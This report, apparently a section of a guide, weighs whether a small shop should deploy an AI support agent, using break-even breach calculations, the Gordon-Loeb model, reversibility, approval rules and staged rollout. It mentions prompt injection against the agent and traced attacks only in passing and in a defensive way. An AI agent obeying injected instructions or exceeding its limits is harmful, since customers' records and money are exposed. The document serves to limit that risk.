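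These reports do not necessarily conflict, because attackers can use AI more often without the total number of break-ins rising, and reports of break-ins take weeks to reach the agency. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. That matches the Spanish agency's view, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their goals.

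No study has yet measured both breach losses and gains in defence on the same systems over time, so the overall balance is unknown, but the evidence suggests that it differs between organisations. Companies that maintain widely used software, or that can update every customer's copy themselves, may well gain more from AI than their attackers do. A company that takes weeks to install a patch probably loses, because attackers now work faster than before and it does not.

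The shop can influence which group it belongs to. Chismon suggests that organisations start with low-risk uses of AI and judge each proposed automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that standard, the shop could let a model read each day's security advisories and list those that affect its software, since a person can easily catch a mistake. It could also have a model look for flaws in a copy of the harness. It should not yet let an agent change the firewall or install patches on the live server by itself.

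## Deciding whether a deployment is worth its risk

An agent is worth running if it leaves the operator better off than the best alternative would, after the operator has counted the cost of keeping it secure and the losses from a possible breach:

Yearly net benefit = value of the work saved − running cost − security upkeep − cost of ordinary errors − (yearly chance of a breach × cost of a breach)

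The best alternative might be a simple script or a web form, or it might be to drop the task.

### The support agent's figures

All figures here are illustrative. The shop's 400 emails a day come to about 48,000 tickets a year if each customer's problem takes three emails. A ticket takes about 15 minutes by hand. The agent saves only six of those minutes, because staff still approve the larger refunds and handle unusual cases. An hour of support work costs $40, made up of a $25 wage plus taxes, equipment and supervision.

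| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Work saved: 48,000 tickets, 6 minutes each, at $40 an hour | $192,000 |
| Running cost: the model, hosting and a share of the cost of building the agent | −$30,000 |
| Security upkeep: register, tests, patches, monitoring and drills | −$60,000 |
| Ordinary errors: mistakes costing $25 each in 1% of tickets | −$12,000 |
| **Net benefit before breach losses** | **$90,000** |

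Errors could cost more than the table's errors row shows. The shop's own test allows the wrong action in up to 5% of runs. At that rate, if each mistake cost $25, errors would cost $60,000 and the net benefit would fall to $42,000.

No published study gives the shop's yearly chance of a breach, so it is easier to calculate the chance at which the agent would break even. If a breach exposes the whole customer database and costs $1.5 million, the break-even chance is 6% a year, which makes the expected loss $90,000. If tighter permissions limit an attacker to a few customers' records and cut the cost to $300,000, the break-even chance rises to 30%. The shop probably can't tell a 4% chance from an 8% one, but it may be fairly confident that its chance of a breach is below 30%.

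The result is very sensitive to the time saved:

| Minutes saved per ticket | Net benefit before breach losses | Break-even chance, $1.5 million breach | Break-even chance, $300,000 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $90,000 | 6% | 30% |
| 4.5 | $42,000 | 2.8% | 14% |
| 3 | −$6,000 | None | None |

If the time saved is halved, the agent loses money even if nobody attacks it. Each minute saved per ticket is worth $32,000 a year, so the agent needs to save about 3.2 minutes per ticket to cover its other costs.

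### Measuring the time saved

Estimates of time saved are often wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. But in a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. That would save about two minutes on a 15-minute ticket, too little to pay for the shop's agent.

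The models in both studies are well out of date, and an agent that completes a ticket should save more than an assistant that suggests wording. The shop should still measure its own saving. It can assign tickets at random to staff with and without the agent, and count all the time people spend on each ticket, including time spent on approvals, corrections and customers who write back to complain.

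### A returns page, or better packaging

Suppose the shop could instead build a web page where customers enter an order number, upload a photograph and get a refund under fixed rules. It would handle only a third of the tickets, or 16,000 a year, saving $64,000. Running it, correcting its errors and covering its small breach risk would cost $19,000, leaving a net saving of $45,000.

The agent now has to make more than $45,000 instead of more than zero, so the breach probabilities at which it breaks even halve, to 3% for the $1.5 million breach and 15% for the $300,000 one. The page is also safer if the estimates are too optimistic. If the time saved per ticket were three minutes, the page would still make $13,000 a year. If the shop already has the page, the agent would handle only the other 32,000 tickets and add $40,000 a year before breach losses.

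Dropping the task is sometimes better still. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. If many of the shop's tickets are about cracked kettles, it could ship them in stronger boxes instead of having an agent answer the complaints.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that teams write down why they need an agent before they design one. Their record has six criteria: steps that nobody can specify in advance, unstructured information, actions across several systems, progress that someone can check, limited risk, and a measurable advantage over simpler methods. Some conditions rule out an agent no matter how many criteria it meets, such as when a fixed workflow already does the job adequately. They give two examples: a hospital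 discharge agent that passes all six criteria, and a code review agent that fails four, for which the team would instead use a simpler system built on a language model.

The support agent meets most of these criteria, but it is weakest on the first, because handling damaged goods and late parcels follows predictable steps. The researchers consulted two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested the record on real projects, so the record is best used as a checklist.

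### Conditions that favour an agent

High ticket volume helps justify deploying the agent because its $60,000 upkeep stays roughly the same however many tickets it handles. Each ticket contributes about $3.13 towards that upkeep after running costs and errors. With a 3% yearly chance of a $300,000 breach, the agent needs about 22,000 tickets a year to break even. A shop with 5,000 tickets a year would lose money on it.

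**A limited blast radius.** Cutting the cost of a breach from $1.5 million to $300,000 raised the break-even chance of a breach fivefold, with no change to the AI model. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model of a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. In that model, firms give more capable AI broader access, so a breach does more damage. When potential losses are large enough to justify spending on defence, the best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use it and λ is the severity of breach losses.

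With μ and λ both at 3, raising the AI's capability from 1 to 3 lowers the firm's best level of deployment from about 1.5 to 1, in the model's own units. If the firm then contains breaches well enough to bring λ down to 1, the best level rises to about 3.5. The drop caused by higher capability disappears if more capable AI doesn't get broader access, which the operator decides.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for undoing an action completely: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the party responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A wrong note in the customer database can meet all three, but an email that sends one customer's address to another can't meet the third.

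Compensation is a weaker remedy than undoing the action. If the agent cancels an order by mistake, a refund doesn't deliver the birthday present on time. Restoring an old copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, it erased other people's later work. Nearly every reply to a customer is irreversible, but most are harmless, so the shop needs to find the actions that are both irreversible and serious. For irreversible harm, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that neither review nor the ability to undo can replace prevention. Here, prevention means removing the agent's ability to email anyone except the customer on the order.

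A one-minute check costs 67 cents. That is worthwhile for a refund with a 1% chance of a $200 mistake, where the expected loss is $2, but not for a routine reply with a 1% chance of a $25 mistake, where it is 25 cents. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recorded agent runs and found that it would have required about 1.6 approvals per harmless run. At that rate, with half a minute per approval, the shop would spend about $25,000 a year on checking. The rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that added almost as many interruptions.

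**A funded owner.** Cancelling the $60,000 upkeep would raise the agent's net benefit to $150,000 only if the risk from a breach stayed the same. If a breach would cost $1.5 million, the shop would be worse off once the yearly chance of one rose by more than four percentage points. If a breach would cost $300,000, the chance would have to rise by more than 20 points. But using the $300,000 figure makes the cut look safer than it is, because losses stay that low only while somebody keeps the agent's permissions narrow, which is part of the upkeep.

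### Where expected value misleads

Suppose the shop has $500,000 in reserve and faces a 3% yearly chance of a $1.5 million breach. The expected loss is $45,000 a year, and after subtracting it the agent still seems to earn the shop $45,000 a year. But over ten years the shop has about a 26% chance of at least one such breach (1 − 0.97^10), and the first would bankrupt it, leaving no later profits to make up the loss. The shop should first use narrower permissions or insurance to make sure it could survive the worst plausible breach, and only then compare expected gains and losses.

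The calculation also leaves out other people's losses. A breach might cost the shop $300,000 and its customers another $1.2 million in fraud and lost time. The break-even chance of a breach is 30% if the shop counts only its own losses, but counting everyone's brings it back down to 6%. In Choi's model, too, harm to outsiders widens the range of conditions in which restraint is better for society. Customers never agreed to this risk and get little of the saving, so the shop should include their losses even where no law requires it to compensate them.

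### The Gordon–Loeb limit on security spending

Once the shop has decided to run the agent, it has to decide how much to spend on protecting it. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security, and L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), so the net benefit is:

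[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without extra security.

The best amount to spend is often well below that. In one family of functions, spending z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how effective the spending is. With α = 0.00001, β = 1, a potential loss L of $400,000 and v = 50%, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best amount to spend is $41,421, or 20.7% of the expected loss. Spending that much lowers the expected loss to about $141,000, and each further dollar would reduce it by less than a dollar.

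The result assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, makes one decision for one period, and faces a single threat that it can't deter. It also assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, new security has no fixed costs, and no loss is catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds more generally. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't, giving an example that meets all their mathematical conditions but justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%.

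*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on agents and concludes that an organisation spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. That conclusion is too strong, given Willemson's examples and the assumption about fixed costs. The shop's $60,000 of upkeep would be within 37% only if the expected loss without any upkeep were at least $163,000, or about an 11% yearly chance of the $1.5 million breach. But much of the upkeep is a fixed cost, such as building the tests, and some of it prevents ordinary errors rather than breaches. If the upkeep exceeds the limit, the shop should look for waste but not cut the budget automatically.

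Gordon and Loeb's less famous finding, that the weakest point is not always the best place to spend, may be more useful. The best place is where each dollar most reduces the expected loss. The support agent's weakest point is probably the model's openness to prompt injection, but limiting each run to one customer's records may reduce the expected loss more than adding another filter would.

### Low-risk tasks only, or faster adoption

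The six agencies, ASD's ACSC and its partners, might advise against the support agent whatever the calculation showed. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The support agent opens customer records and pays out money, so its work is hard to describe as non-sensitive. The same rule seems to exclude the hospital discharge agent that Arora and colleagues consider justified.

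Some security specialists at companies that sell to defenders think that holding back from deploying AI is the greater danger, at least in cyber defence. Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells threat alerts, told a conference in June that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail" (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”*). He gave the example of React2Shell, a software flaw that attackers exploited within hours, whereas a team without AI might have needed days to work out its response. *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Galina Antova, who runs the autonomous defence company Kai, expects AI to give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months if organisations invest in faster defence.

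The UK government partly shares this view, though it has no such product to sell. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has a blueprint for machine-speed national cyber defence with agents built in. The NCSC, which co-wrote the cautious guidance, foresees agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a human.

The case for speed exposes a real gap in the agencies' advice, because waiting is risky too. React2Shell showed how little time defenders may have, and a rule based only on the harm an agent might do leaves out the harm it might prevent. The agencies can reply that a defensive agent needs broad access, which makes it a valuable target, and that a wrong decision can shut down the business. Speed also solves only part of the problem. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon cites a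 maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. Even with faster analysis, people still have to approve a budget and settle who takes the blame for an outage.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Slowik's examples are agents that gather information and write reports, and he expects people to keep making the decisions. The harder question is whether agents should take disruptive action on their own. Experts in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* say organisations may have to automate decisions they have so far avoided automating because of the risk to the business.

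The cost of a false alarm can help determine which actions an agent should be allowed to take. Suppose one alarm in 50 is real and a quick response to a real one saves $10,000, an average of $200 per alarm. Letting the agent disconnect a laptop for an hour is worthwhile if a false alarm costs $40 in lost work, but letting it take the website offline is not worthwhile if a false alarm costs $5,000 in lost sales.

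None of this justifies deploying the shop's support agent, because attackers gain nothing when the shop is slow to answer a complaint. The agencies' rule is a sensible default for an operator that can't estimate its losses or contain a break-in. It is probably too strict for a shop that has capped refunds, limited each run to one customer and tested those limits, though the shop should be able to show that they work.

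### Widening the agent's role in stages

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, and extending or withdrawing them as results come in. The NCSC's summary of the guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine, adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The shop might use these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Results that justify the next stage |
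|---|---|---|
| 1. Four weeks | Draft replies and propose refunds, while staff carry out every action | Staff agree with at least 95% of its proposals |
| 2. Three months, with a random 10% of tickets | Send replies and pay refunds of up to $50 | At least 5 minutes saved per ticket, costly mistakes in no more than 1%, and a successful shutdown drill |
| 3. Three months, with half of tickets | The same, and propose refunds of up to $200 for approval | The same results, and staff who still reject the bad requests planted to test them |
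| 4. All tickets | The same | A yearly review |

The shop should set these thresholds before the first stage. Arora and colleagues point out that without a threshold fixed in advance, no result could show that the decision to use an agent was wrong.

A small pilot loses money because it needs nearly as much upkeep as a full deployment. The second stage, in which the agent handles 10% of tickets, costs the shop about $11,000 over three months and lets it find out whether the agent saves six minutes per ticket or three.

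The pilot provides much less evidence about breaches. Even if the yearly chance of one were 30%, the shop would have about a 91% chance of getting through three months without one. Three months without a breach is therefore a poor reason to give the agent more access. The shop can judge the risk better from the attacks that the agent's limits blocked, the results of hostile tests and the time taken to revoke a key in a drill.

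The shop should narrow the agent's role by going back one stage if costly mistakes rise above 2% or staff begin approving the planted requests. If the upkeep budget is cut, the shop should remove the agent's refund tool before the agent's tests lapse. If a customer's details reach a stranger, the shop should stop the agent at once, find and close the route the details took, and then restart at the first stage.

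With a 3% yearly chance of a $300,000 breach, the agent has to save about 3.5 minutes per ticket to break even. If it still saves less than that after one round of improvements, the shop should retire it. The shop should also retire the agent if nobody will take responsibility for it, or if a simpler system now handles most of the tickets.

The shop should also redo the calculation when the threat changes. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". At each review, the shop should ignore what it has already spent building the agent, because retiring the agent won't recover that money.
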